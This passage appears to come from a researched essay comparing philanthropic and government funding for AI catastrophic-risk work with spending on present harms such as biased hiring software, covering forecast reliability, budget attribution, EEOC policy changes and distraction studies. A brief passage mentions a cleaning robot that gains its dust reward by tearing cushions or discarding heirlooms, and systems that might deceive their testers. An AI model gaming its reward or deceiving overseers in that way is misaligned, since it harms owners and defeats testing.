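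Measuring the same risk in DALYs allows a comparison with medicine. Suppose the average American has 40 years left to live. A 1% chance of extinction per decade would then be a burden of 13.6 million DALYs a year for the United States, one and a half times that of ischaemic heart disease in 2019. The $1.85 billion would be about $136 per DALY, close to the $161 that the NIH spent on heart disease. At 0.01% per decade, the burden would be about 136,000 DALYs a year, roughly the same as that of sudden infant death syndrome, and spending would be $13,600 per DALY, nearly twice the NIH's figure for AIDS.

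The comparison's flaws don't consistently favor either side. It counts only American lives, although the spending is meant to protect everyone, and it compares thirteen funders' money with that of a single government agency. But it shows that AI safety could look about as well funded as an ordinary medical research field, or extremely well funded, depending on a probability that nobody can measure.

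Spending per expected death would equal the cost of saving a life only if one year's grants removed that year's entire risk. The $226 per expected death for AI safety therefore can't be compared directly with the roughly $7,500 it costs to save a child's life with malaria nets. To match nets, $1.85 billion of AI safety grants would have to prevent about 247,000 expected deaths, which means lowering the probability of extinction by 0.003 percentage points. The grants would need to remove 0.3% of the risk if it is 1% per decade, or 30% if it is 0.01%.

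### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on estimates of the probability of extinction from AI. They consider three ways to justify such an estimate. The first is to use past events, as insurers do for car accidents, but there is no set of similar events for extinction by AI. The second is to use theory. Astronomers can work out the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of small impacts, but no comparable theory covers technological progress and how people will govern it. The third is to use personal judgement, but people's estimates vary enormously.

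Estimates of AI risk varied widely in a forecasting tournament in late 2022, even though participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%, and the median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%. A follow-up project chose 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

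The table spreads each of these probabilities evenly over 75 years and counts every catastrophe as killing everyone alive. Counting catastrophes this way overstates deaths where forecasters had in mind one that some people would survive.

| Who gave the estimate | Probability by 2100 | Expected deaths a year | 2026 funding per expected death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 20% | 21.9 million | $85 |
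| Median AI expert | 3% | 3.3 million | $564 |
| Median superforecaster | 0.38% | 415,000 | $4,450 |
| Sceptical group | 0.12% | 131,000 | $14,100 |

Forecasters' track records cannot show which estimate to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would hugely overstate a one-in-a-million risk, yet under a common scoring rule it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that the other was better. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to become AI safety researchers or forecasters, which would push published estimates up.

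Some replies accept that the numbers are weak but dispute what follows. In a comment on the essay, Aryeh Englander argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI is unnecessary or would make things worse. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, but Englander thought policies should also help if the risk is high.

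Molly Hickman (2024), who works at the forecasting website Metaculus, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that describing a risk in words involves the same guesses as giving a number, but makes them harder to see. She notes that people disagree widely about what "very unlikely" means. With numbers, people can also say in advance what would change their minds. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, news coverage was contradictory, while the Metaculus forecast of an invasion rose from 34% in mid-December to 70% two weeks before it happened.

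The Ukraine example supports forecasting in general more than it supports extinction forecasts. The invasion question was answered within months, and forecasters had earlier wars to learn from. Hickman herself says that the exact spread of extinction estimates matters less to policymakers than spotting the events that could lead to disaster. Forecasts of some of those events can be tested sooner. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, included questions about smaller AI disasters and losses from cybercrime as well as the deaths of more than 10% of humanity.

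Narayanan and Kapoor also apply their objection only to public policy, because governments owe citizens a justification when they restrict what people may do. They accept that forecasts may be useful to private decision-makers, such as the foundations that provide most of the money discussed here. These foundations can act on weaker evidence than a government would need to justify a ban.

If a donor does use the estimates but is unsure which is right, the higher ones tend to have more effect on the expected loss. Someone who gives equal weight to a 1% and a 0.01% chance per decade should act as if the chance were 0.505%, about half the higher figure and fifty times the lower one. Even a 1-in-100 belief that the higher figure is right adds as much expected loss as the lower figure would if it were certain to be right. The main issue is then whether the higher figure deserves any weight, and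 Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has given a good enough reason to take it seriously.

It is also unclear how much safety work the probability assumes. Another commenter on the essay observed that an estimate of asteroid risk can leave out human action, but an estimate of AI risk can't, because people build the AI. Companies try to make their systems controllable as part of normal product development. A forecaster may therefore give a low probability because they expect a lot of safety work, and it would be a mistake to use that number as a reason to cut the work's funding.

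### Future generations

None of these figures includes people who might be born later. In one version, Jones includes a future population as large as today's and values each life at twice the remaining life of an average American now. This raises optimal spending in his main case from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. A donor who counted every possible future generation would get a far larger number.

Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, think a democratic government can't use this argument because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They believe ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts only present people, already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the unlimited version of the argument to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes belief in God rational however unlikely it is that God exists.

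### Measuring present harms

Researchers have estimated the dollar cost of some present harms. In a 2022 article in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, Robert Bartlett and colleagues estimated that Black and Latino mortgage borrowers in the United States pay over $450 million a year more in interest than other borrowers with the same credit risk. The figure covers all kinds of lenders, so algorithms account for only part of it. But online lenders that rely on algorithms had similar gaps on some common types of mortgage.

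Fraud losses are larger and harder to attribute to AI. Americans reported $16.6 billion of losses from internet crime to the FBI in 2024. That total leaves out the many victims who do not report, and it includes crimes that would have worked just as well without AI. If a tenth of the reported losses would not have happened without AI, AI would account for $1.66 billion.

Adding the extra mortgage interest would bring the harm to about $2.1 billion a year. The $100 million a year from Humanity AI would be about 5 cents for each dollar of harm. For catastrophic risk, a 0.01% chance of extinction per decade means 3,400 expected American deaths a year, or a loss of $34 billion at $10 million per life. The $1.85 billion expected from the thirteen funders is also about 5 cents per dollar.

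That apparent balance depends heavily on the assumptions behind it. At a 1% chance per decade, catastrophic risk would receive about a twentieth of a cent per dollar of expected loss. If AI were responsible for all reported internet crime, present harms would receive just over half a cent. The present-harms figure also leaves out wrongful arrests, surveillance, discrimination in hiring and every other harm without a published price, so a complete account would make work on present harms look less well funded.

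### Why the two agendas lack a common unit

Even harms with a dollar value fit awkwardly into this kind of calculation. If discrimination leads a lender to charge a borrower $500 too much in interest, the borrower loses $500 and the lender gains it, so an economist who adds up everyone's income finds almost no net loss. The calculation can give more weight to money lost by poorer people, but that accounts for their need rather than the discrimination, which would still be wrong if the borrower were rich.

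Wrongful arrest is a clearer example of harm that measures of health and financial loss can miss. Suppose a face recognition system leads police to the wrong man, who spends a night in a cell and loses $200 in wages. He may lose almost no healthy life as measured in DALYs. Paying him $200 would cover the financial loss, but hardly anyone would say it made the arrest acceptable. Face recognition can also harm people who are never arrested, if they avoid a protest or a public place because they expect cameras there.

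Asking people how much they would pay to avoid such treatment would tend to value the rights of the poor below those of the rich, because what people would pay depends on how much money they have. Estimates of the value of a life have the same weakness. Chevalier notes that European estimates are about half as high as American ones, in line with Europe's lower incomes. A donor who believes that all lives and rights count equally would have to reweight these values before using them in any comparison.

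Some people would reject weighing altogether because they think a person's right not to face discrimination limits what others may do, however large the benefit elsewhere. They can still compare two ways of protecting rights, for instance by how many unlawful decisions each would prevent. But dividing spending by the size of the loss would not help them much in deciding how much a society should spend on enforcing the law.

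Catastrophic risk has a similar problem, because the worst outcomes need not kill anyone. Lashkari lists mass unemployment, concentrated economic and political power, and the loss of the fulfilment people find in work. A permanent loss of human control that killed no one would add nothing to an estimate of expected deaths.

MIT researchers recently tried to put both kinds of risk on a single scale by using several thresholds instead of one unit. They asked 272 experts about 24 risks, ranging from discrimination and loss of privacy to weapons and cyberattacks. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to democracy or privacy on the scale of a civilisation. This lets experts rate discrimination and weapons in the same survey, but the thresholds are not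 equal in value. At $10 million per life, a million deaths would be a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold, and damage to democracy or privacy has no accepted price.

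## How much of the work is paid for by budgets that never mention AI risk?

Nobody knows the total, because most of the organisations that pay for such work don't record which AI risk it reduces. Non-dedicated funding is money spent for another purpose that also reduces an AI risk, such as money for a lawsuit against a biased lender or for a vaccine that would protect people from an engineered virus. To add this money to a total of grants, an analyst has to choose an attribution fraction, the part of each budget to credit to the risk. That choice can change a funding ratio severalfold. Even a carefully chosen fraction can go out of date while the budget stays almost the same, as happened recently at the main US agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination.

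### Old laws and new software

In April 2023 the heads of four US agencies announced that they would use their existing powers against biased software. *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*, by Chopra, Clarke and colleagues, gives examples from each agency. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had told lenders that they could not excuse a breach of credit law by saying their technology was too complex or too new. The Justice Department had argued in court that fair-housing law covers algorithms that screen tenants. The Federal Trade Commission had made companies destroy algorithms trained on data they should not have collected.

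The fourth agency was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work. It had published advice on how disability law applies to hiring software. The joint statement created no new rights and announced no new money. Each agency would pay for the work out of its general budget.

### Adding one agency to the total

Congress gave the EEOC $435.4 million for fiscal year 2026, and the agency requested $455.5 million for 2027, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026). The table adds part of the 2026 amount to the $100 million a year in philanthropy for work on present harms, then compares the total with the $1.85 billion that thirteen funders expect to give for work on catastrophic risk.

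| Share of the EEOC's budget credited to AI harms | Amount added ($ million) | Total for present harms ($ million) | Ratio of catastrophic-risk money to present-harms money |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 18.5 to 1 |
| 1% | 4.4 | 104.4 | 17.7 to 1 |
| 10% | 43.5 | 143.5 | 12.9 to 1 |
| 100% | 435.4 | 535.4 | 3.5 to 1 |

Counting the EEOC's whole budget as spending on AI harms would be absurd, since the agency also deals with sexual harassment, unequal pay and the treatment of pregnant workers. About $65 million of its 2026 money goes to complaints within the federal government. But even if every dollar counted, it would take four agencies of this size to make the two totals equal.

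Choosing between 1% and 10% is harder. One method is to count cases. The EEOC's *FY 2027 Agency Performance Plan and FY 2025 Agency Performance Report* (2026) lists 88,201 new charges, or formal complaints, in fiscal 2025. If about 880 of them concerned hiring software, the fraction would be 1%. The agency's main table of charges sorts them by the law the employer allegedly broke, so it doesn't show how many did.

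Counting cases also gives them equal weight. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle an EEOC lawsuit over software that automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. That suit concerned more than 200 applicants to one company, whereas a successful case against a large software vendor could change how thousands of employers hire. So 1% of the caseload might account for far more than 1% of the agency's effect on AI harms.

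Enforcement agencies have some of their effect without bringing cases. The EEOC told Congress that employers are more likely to obey the law voluntarily when they think the agency might sue. An employer might test its hiring software for this reason in a year when the agency brings no AI cases. The EEOC would be partly responsible for that test, but the test would not appear in the agency's accounts.

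Searching the budget for "AI" would not help either, because the section on AI development in the 2027 request describes the agency's own office tools, including a trial of Microsoft's Copilot and possible chatbots to answer enquiries.

### Why biased software usually calls for one legal theory

American law recognises two kinds of discrimination at work. Disparate treatment means deliberately treating people differently because of their race, sex or another protected trait. The iTutorGroup software is an overt example because someone had written an age limit into it. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group without a good enough job-related reason.

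The Supreme Court adopted the idea of disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. Duke Power required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well, and both excluded more Black applicants than white ones. The Court ruled against the company even though lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

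The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the three steps that a disparate-impact case now follows. The person suing must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative that would disadvantage the group less.

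Suppose hiring software scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women and passes 300 men and 180 women. The women's pass rate is 60% of the men's. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 80% as a sign of disparate impact, so the employer would have to justify the software. Even without receiving anyone's sex as an input, the software could have learned to prefer applicants who resemble the current staff, most of whom are men.

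Something similar happened at Amazon, which abandoned a tool for scanning CVs after finding that it favoured men for technical jobs. The Associated Press' *Civil rights agency drops a key tool used to investigate workplace discrimination* gives this example and quotes Bradford Kelley, an employment lawyer who had been chief counsel to a Republican EEOC commissioner. He said AI systems are more likely to discriminate through disparate impact than through disparate treatment, although disparate-impact claims have historically been less common. A small part of the EEOC's work therefore mattered a great deal for AI.

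### The EEOC drops the theory and keeps most of its budget

In an April 2025 executive order, President Trump told federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact. On 15 September the EEOC ordered its offices to close every charge based only on that theory by the end of the month. The agency still accepts such charges and sends them to the employer, and it tells the workers they may sue at their own expense.

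The EEOC also took down its May 2023 advice on testing AI tools for disparate impact and its 2022 document on AI and disability, according to *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a review by Seyfarth Shaw, a law firm that represents employers. The agency eliminated the jobs of many of its statisticians and labour economists, who are essential for proving that software disadvantages a group.

The EEOC continued to retreat from disparate impact enforcement in 2026. The enforcement plan it issued on 4 June prioritizes disparate treatment over disparate impact, according to the National Law Review's *EEOC Issues New Enforcement Plan for Fiscal Years 2025-2029* (2026). On 30 June it withdrew two other documents that were nearly 40 years old, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency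 has also sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines.

Between those two dates, on 9 June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional. The office argued mainly that employers who fear being sued over unequal results will start making decisions by race. It cited New Haven, Connecticut, where the fire department threw out the results of a promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that discarding the results was itself unlawful discrimination.

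The office would therefore make disparate-impact cases much harder to win. Employers would need to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and the law would presume that selection tests are job-related. In the example of the 1,000 men and 1,000 women, a plausible link between the scores and the work might be enough to defend the software.

Charlotte Burrows rejects the office's argument in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She chaired the EEOC until 2025 and signed the 2023 joint statement. She points out that the law forbids only unjustified disparities and protects workers of every race. An employer can keep a job-related requirement if no less discriminatory alternative exists. She also thinks the law gives employers a reason to check that hiring software predicts performance at all, which benefits both employers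 and applicants.

The disagreement matters for anyone trying to fix biased software. A developer could narrow a racial gap by adding points to some applicants' scores because of their race, which would be open discrimination, or by removing an input that has nothing to do with the job. But the Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, and on that view a company might be safer if it never looked for the gap.

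The opinion binds only the EEOC and is not a court ruling, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. It leaves the statute in place, and workers can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves or under state law, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026).

The EEOC's funding barely reflects this change. It fell about 4%, from $455 million in 2025 to $435.4 million in 2026. That was the largest cut in the agency's history, according to AFGE, a union that represents its staff. Staffing fell by 11%, from the equivalent of 2,027 full-time workers to 1,803. House Republicans have proposed a larger cut for 2027, to $379.5 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *House Republicans Propose $55 Million Funding Cut for EEOC* (2026).

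The change doesn't show in the EEOC's overall results either. In fiscal 2025 the agency recovered almost $660 million for 17,680 people, its third-highest total in recent history. Its largest public settlement in nearly 20 years, $21 million from Columbia University, was over antisemitic harassment of employees and had nothing to do with hiring software. Littler (2026), another employers' law firm, counted about 97 EEOC lawsuits on substantive issues in fiscal 2026. According to Seyfarth Shaw, the agency filed 94 in 2022, when it still pursued disparate impact, and 144 in 2023.

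Suppose that 10% of the EEOC's work once reduced AI harms and that 90% of that work depended on disparate impact. Without disparate impact, the correct attribution fraction would be 1%. Using 1% instead of 10% would lower the amount of the 2026 budget credited to AI harms from $43.5 million to $4.4 million and raise the funding ratio from 12.9 to 17.7. An analyst who kept using 10% would miss a 90% fall in the relevant work.

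### Private lawsuits and state agencies

The best-known private case is against Workday, whose software many companies use to manage job applications. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim.

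On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to stop the job applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments. Workday says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software and that each employer decides which features to switch on and whom to reject. It also says there is no evidence that the software scored the great majority of the applicants who joined the case. Of the employers they had applied to, 112 had enabled one of the disputed features and nearly 500 had not, yet applicants reported the same rejection or silence from both groups.

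The court has not accepted these claims and will hear them on 9 March 2027. A judge has separately allowed claims under California law to go ahead, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

The case shows how hard it can be for private lawyers to replace a public agency. A rejected applicant usually can't tell whether software was involved. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained did not include it. Unlike private lawyers, the EEOC can force an employer to hand over information early in an investigation, before anyone has sued. Seyfarth Shaw doubts that private lawyers will fill the gap, because large hiring cases are expensive and victims are hard to identify.

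No list of grants includes what the lawyers on either side of the Workday case have spent. Adding that money to the total spent on present harms would create another problem, because a company's legal defence responds to an alleged AI harm without reducing it.

State agencies have their own powers to investigate discrimination. Under agreements with the EEOC, state and local agencies resolved 40,923 charges in fiscal 2025, while the EEOC itself resolved 90,743. The EEOC paid about $30 million towards the state and local agencies' work, so adding federal and state budgets together could count this money twice.

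The Maryland Commission on Civil Rights has a budget of $7.4 million for fiscal 2027, including federal money for housing and employment cases, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Analysis of the FY 2027 Maryland Executive Budget* (2026). Its 49 regular staff positions cover all the kinds of discrimination it handles. Counting 10% of its budget as spending on AI harms would add $740,000, which is less than the largest grant available in Humanity AI's open call. One investigation of a complex hiring system could use up much of that amount.

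### European regulators and company moderators

In the European Union, data-protection authorities can act against some AI harms without proving that a system disadvantages a protected group. EU law restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that calculating a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the result. In 2024 the Dutch authority fined Clearview AI €30.5 million for building a face recognition database from people's photographs without their consent.

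A fine is a poor measure of what the work cost. The Dutch authority might have spent far less than €30.5 million on the investigation, and a fine doesn't reduce any harm if the company ignores it. The authorities' budgets are a better measure of effort, but they also pay for work on lost medical records, unwanted marketing and office cameras. Deciding how much of each budget to credit to AI raises the same difficulty as with the EEOC.

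Companies' trust-and-safety departments, which remove harmful content and fake accounts, may spend more than all of these agencies. In January 2024, TikTok's chief executive told the US Senate that the company expected to spend more than $2 billion on trust and safety that year. If 1% of that spending reduced AI harms, it would add $20 million to the total for present harms. If 10% did, it would add $200 million, and the basic ratio would fall from 18.5 to about 6.

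Nobody has shown which figure is closer. Moderators remove AI-generated pornography and scams, but they also remove videos of violence that have no connection with AI. If a company's own recommendation system spreads a dangerous video and a moderator takes it down, counting the moderator's salary as spending on AI harms would make the company look more helpful the more such videos its system spread. Counting only the damage that remains after moderation would avoid this, but a donor would not learn how much effort the moderation took.

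### Does academic research make AI safety less neglected?

Totals for catastrophic risk have similar gaps. In 2020 the researcher Gavin Leech argued that universities contributed more to AI safety than people in the field recognised. Few people worked explicitly on the dangers of advanced AI, even compared with a single academic specialism. Much ordinary AI research helps make today's systems reliable, and some of that work should also help with more powerful ones.

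Leech estimated the academic contribution by counting researchers and applying an 80% discount, because most of them had other aims. One critic thought the discount was far too small, arguing that the hardest problems need people who focus on them and that researchers working explicitly on safety had done about 70% of the valuable work.

To see how large the disagreement is, suppose there are 100 dedicated safety researchers and 1,000 academics whose work is somewhat relevant. With Leech's discount, the academics count as 200 dedicated researchers and do two-thirds of the work. For the dedicated researchers to do 70% of it, the academics would have to count as only 43, a discount of about 96%. Another commenter thought that not being motivated by the risk might reduce the value of someone's work by anywhere from 10% to 98%, which would put the academics' share of the work anywhere from 90%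 down to 17%.

Leech picked out nine useful academic contributions from two decades. The critic replied that two results from dedicated researchers in the previous year seemed more important. Leech accepted that the nine were just ones he had come across. He later concluded that his numbers were wrong but his argument was sound, and wanted someone to replace the headcount with a measure of progress on the real problem.

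Companies also have commercial reasons to do some of this work. A cleaning robot rewarded only for removing dust might throw away a dusty heirloom or tear open a cushion to get at the dust inside. Nobody would buy it until its makers found a better way to specify what they wanted. A person who installs AI systems in hospitals described building extra software to spot unusual scans and check that each image showed the right part of the body.

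These incentives are strongest for failures that customers notice. A method that keeps a cleaning robot away from cushions may not control a system that can deceive the people testing it. Academic research can also leave gaps, because interest in one part of safety doesn't make up for neglect of another if both are necessary.

Another objection is that every cause gets some help from outsiders, so Leech's argument makes AI safety less attractive than another cause only if AI safety gets more of that help. Universities also study biased algorithms, privacy and employment law, so anyone who adds academic work to the total for catastrophic risk should do the same for present harms.

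### Pandemics, computer security and government institutes

Some of the worst scenarios involve people using AI to design a biological virus or attack essential computer systems. Governments already fund defenses against both, whether or not the attacker uses AI. In 2024, the US government's main agency for developing emergency vaccines and treatments, BARDA, had a budget of about $1 billion, and its cybersecurity agency, CISA, had about $2.9 billion.

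The table uses those figures as if they were current and credits part of them to catastrophic risk.

| Share of the EEOC credited to present harms | Share of BARDA and CISA credited to catastrophic risk | Funding ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 12.9 to 1 |
| 10% | 10% | 15.6 to 1 |
| 1% | 10% | 21.5 to 1 |
| 100% | 100% | 10.7 to 1 |

Crediting 10% of the EEOC's budget to present harms and none of the security agencies' budgets gives a ratio of 12.9 to 1. Crediting 1% of the EEOC's budget and 10% of the security agencies' budgets gives 21.5 to 1, a wider gap than in the philanthropic totals alone. Cybersecurity spending also reduces ordinary fraud and theft of personal data, so part of CISA's credited share arguably belongs under present harms.

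The share of a budget credited to AI risk can grow without anyone doing more work. Suppose AI accounts for 1% of the expected deaths from engineered pandemics, and an analyst credits 1% of BARDA's budget to AI risk. If new models raise AI's share of the danger to 20%, the same method credits $200 million instead of $10 million. Funding for AI risk appears to have grown twentyfold, even though people are in more danger and BARDA is doing no more to protect them. Similarly, if more employers start using biased hiring software, the amount credited from an anti-discrimination agency's budget grows even if the budget stays the same.

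Government institutes that study AI, by contrast, have budgets dedicated to AI. They are missing from the totals only because those totals count private donors. Britain announced £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. The institute tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, so most of its budget belongs under catastrophic risk, though it also works on crimes such as fraud.

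Even the budget of the UK's AI Security Institute is a weak guide to which risks its staff work on. When the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A researcher who classified the institute's spending by its old name and remit could have credited some of it to the wrong agenda.

### Does existing spending replace dedicated work or depend on it?

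A donor needs to know whether spending from budgets that never mention AI risk makes the next grant more or less useful. An agency's spending makes a grant to a charity less useful if the two do similar work, because the agency has already taken the easiest cases. It makes the grant more useful if the agency relies on evidence the charity produces.

Let D be the philanthropic money for present harms and N the credited part of the EEOC's budget. If either kind of money can replace the other and returns are logarithmic, the good done depends on ln(D + N), and the value of the next philanthropic dollar is proportional to 1/(D + N). If neither is effective without the other, the good done can be modeled simply as √(D × N), and the value of the next philanthropic dollar is proportional to √(N/D).

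Suppose D is $100 million and N falls from $43.5 million to $4.4 million, as in the earlier example. The EEOC's retreat then makes the next philanthropic dollar about 38% more valuable if the two kinds of spending replace each other, and about 68% less valuable if they depend on each other. The funding ratio rises from 12.9 to 17.7 in both cases.

The EEOC has probably done both kinds of work. It paid for investigations that a worker or charity would struggle to afford, so a legal charity that takes over an abandoned case could now do more good than before. It also had statisticians who could turn a suspicious pattern into a legal claim, but a researcher who finds a biased hiring tool today can't count on the agency to act on the finding.

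Evidence can still be useful without a federal agency to act on it. Several companies restricted their sales of face recognition after Joy Buolamwini's audits, and private lawyers or state officials can use research in court. Some employers also test their software voluntarily. After the EEOC changed its policy, the job site Indeed told the Associated Press that it was keeping all its checks for disparate impact. A grant for testing hiring software is therefore likely to do more good if the researchers have already found a company, lawyer or state official willing to act on what they find.

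For catastrophic risks, a vaccine factory may help against an engineered virus even if no AI safety group exists. A cybersecurity agency depends more on work dedicated to AI risk if it needs tests such as Cybench to learn what new models can do. Academic research may depend on such work too. One supporter of Leech's view thought that if motivation matters as much as critics believe, persuading existing academics to work on the right problems could bring huge gains. A small grant might then redirect a researcher whose salary and laboratory a university already pays for.

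## Do attention and regulation follow the money?

Attention and regulation do not closely follow funding. Work on catastrophic risk receives several times as much dedicated funding as work on present harms, but most American state laws and bills on AI deal with discrimination or consumer decisions. State legislators' reports on AI also concentrate on bias and misinformation. A law's effects can also have little to do with how much anyone spent on passing or enforcing it.

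### The claim that catastrophe distracts from present harms

Many critics, including Joy Buolamwini, said in 2023 that talk of extinction diverts attention and resources from existing harms. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the journal *Nature*, quotes the journal's editors urging people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

In a more recent version of this argument, Kayser-Bril (2026) accuses the industry of doing this on purpose. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer damaging science by calling for more research. He thinks AI companies protect themselves by flooding public debate with possible future risks. Even if he is right about their motives, his claim still needs evidence that the strategy works.

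In the magazine *Noema*, Blake Richards and three co-authors suggested a mechanism: people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance, replied that we can't tell from limited attention alone which topics lose out. News about extinction might displace stories that have nothing to do with AI, or it might interest readers in AI's other dangers.

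### Grunewald's evidence from 2023

Grunewald found that people on both sides asserted their view without checking it, so he looked for data in late 2023. Public interest in extinction had jumped in spring 2023, after the release of GPT-4, an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and a statement on extinction risk signed by the heads of leading AI companies.

He used Google search data from January 2022 onwards to estimate how interest in extinction affected interest in 14 other topics, controlling for general interest in AI. For ten of them, including algorithmic bias, he could not distinguish the effect from zero. The table shows the other four. Each figure is the change in interest in that topic, in standard deviations, associated with a rise of one standard deviation in searches about extinction.

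| Search topic | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 |

These effects are fairly small. A change of 0.3 would take a topic from its median week to about the 62nd percentile. Searches for copyright rose by 1.3 standard deviations after extinction became a big story, so the negative figure means the model would have predicted an even larger rise without the extinction story. Copyright also covers much besides AI.

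Grunewald called this weak evidence and accepted that his model was wrong in at least one respect, because it assumes that no unmeasured event affects both kinds of search. If a famous researcher gave an interview about extinction and bias, searches for both would rise without either causing the other.

He also looked at grants. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. The foundation's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by Timnit Gebru, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on current harms but did not say over what period.

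These grants are evidence against a sudden collapse in funding, but Grunewald noted that foundations take months to decide and that MacArthur's 2023 grants might predate the surge of interest. The grants also don't show how much foundations would have given if nobody had mentioned extinction. Ford might have given even more, since the release of ChatGPT drew money to AI causes of every kind.

Grunewald found mixed evidence in government policy. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". At Britain's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to catastrophe. Grunewald counted the summit as some evidence that catastrophic risks were crowding out present harms, though its organisers had said that other international bodies were better placed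 to handle present harms. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, so it can't be used to judge current policy.

Grunewald later decided that the argument about distraction mattered less than he had thought, because people who agreed about the size of each risk would have little reason to have it.

### What happens when people read about extinction

The best direct test comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, recruited 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, recruited 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, another 4,800 Americans.

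One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts differed in content rather than tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

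The next table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group. The p-value in brackets is the chance of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they adjusted the p-values for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | Scale | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
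| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28 (under 0.01) | not asked | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1–5 | +0.18 (under 0.01) | not asked | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 1–10 | not asked | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate risks | 1–10 | not asked | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Only one result supports the distraction claim. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of 10. That result narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance and did not appear again in the larger third experiment. Across all groups, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

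The paper's title goes further than its results, which Hoes and Gilardi describe more carefully as no consistent evidence of distraction. The results are no better as evidence that worries about AI reinforce one another, as a forum post citing the paper suggests in its title, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. If they did, concern about immediate harms should have risen. It rose in the first experiment, but the smaller rise in the third could easily be chance.

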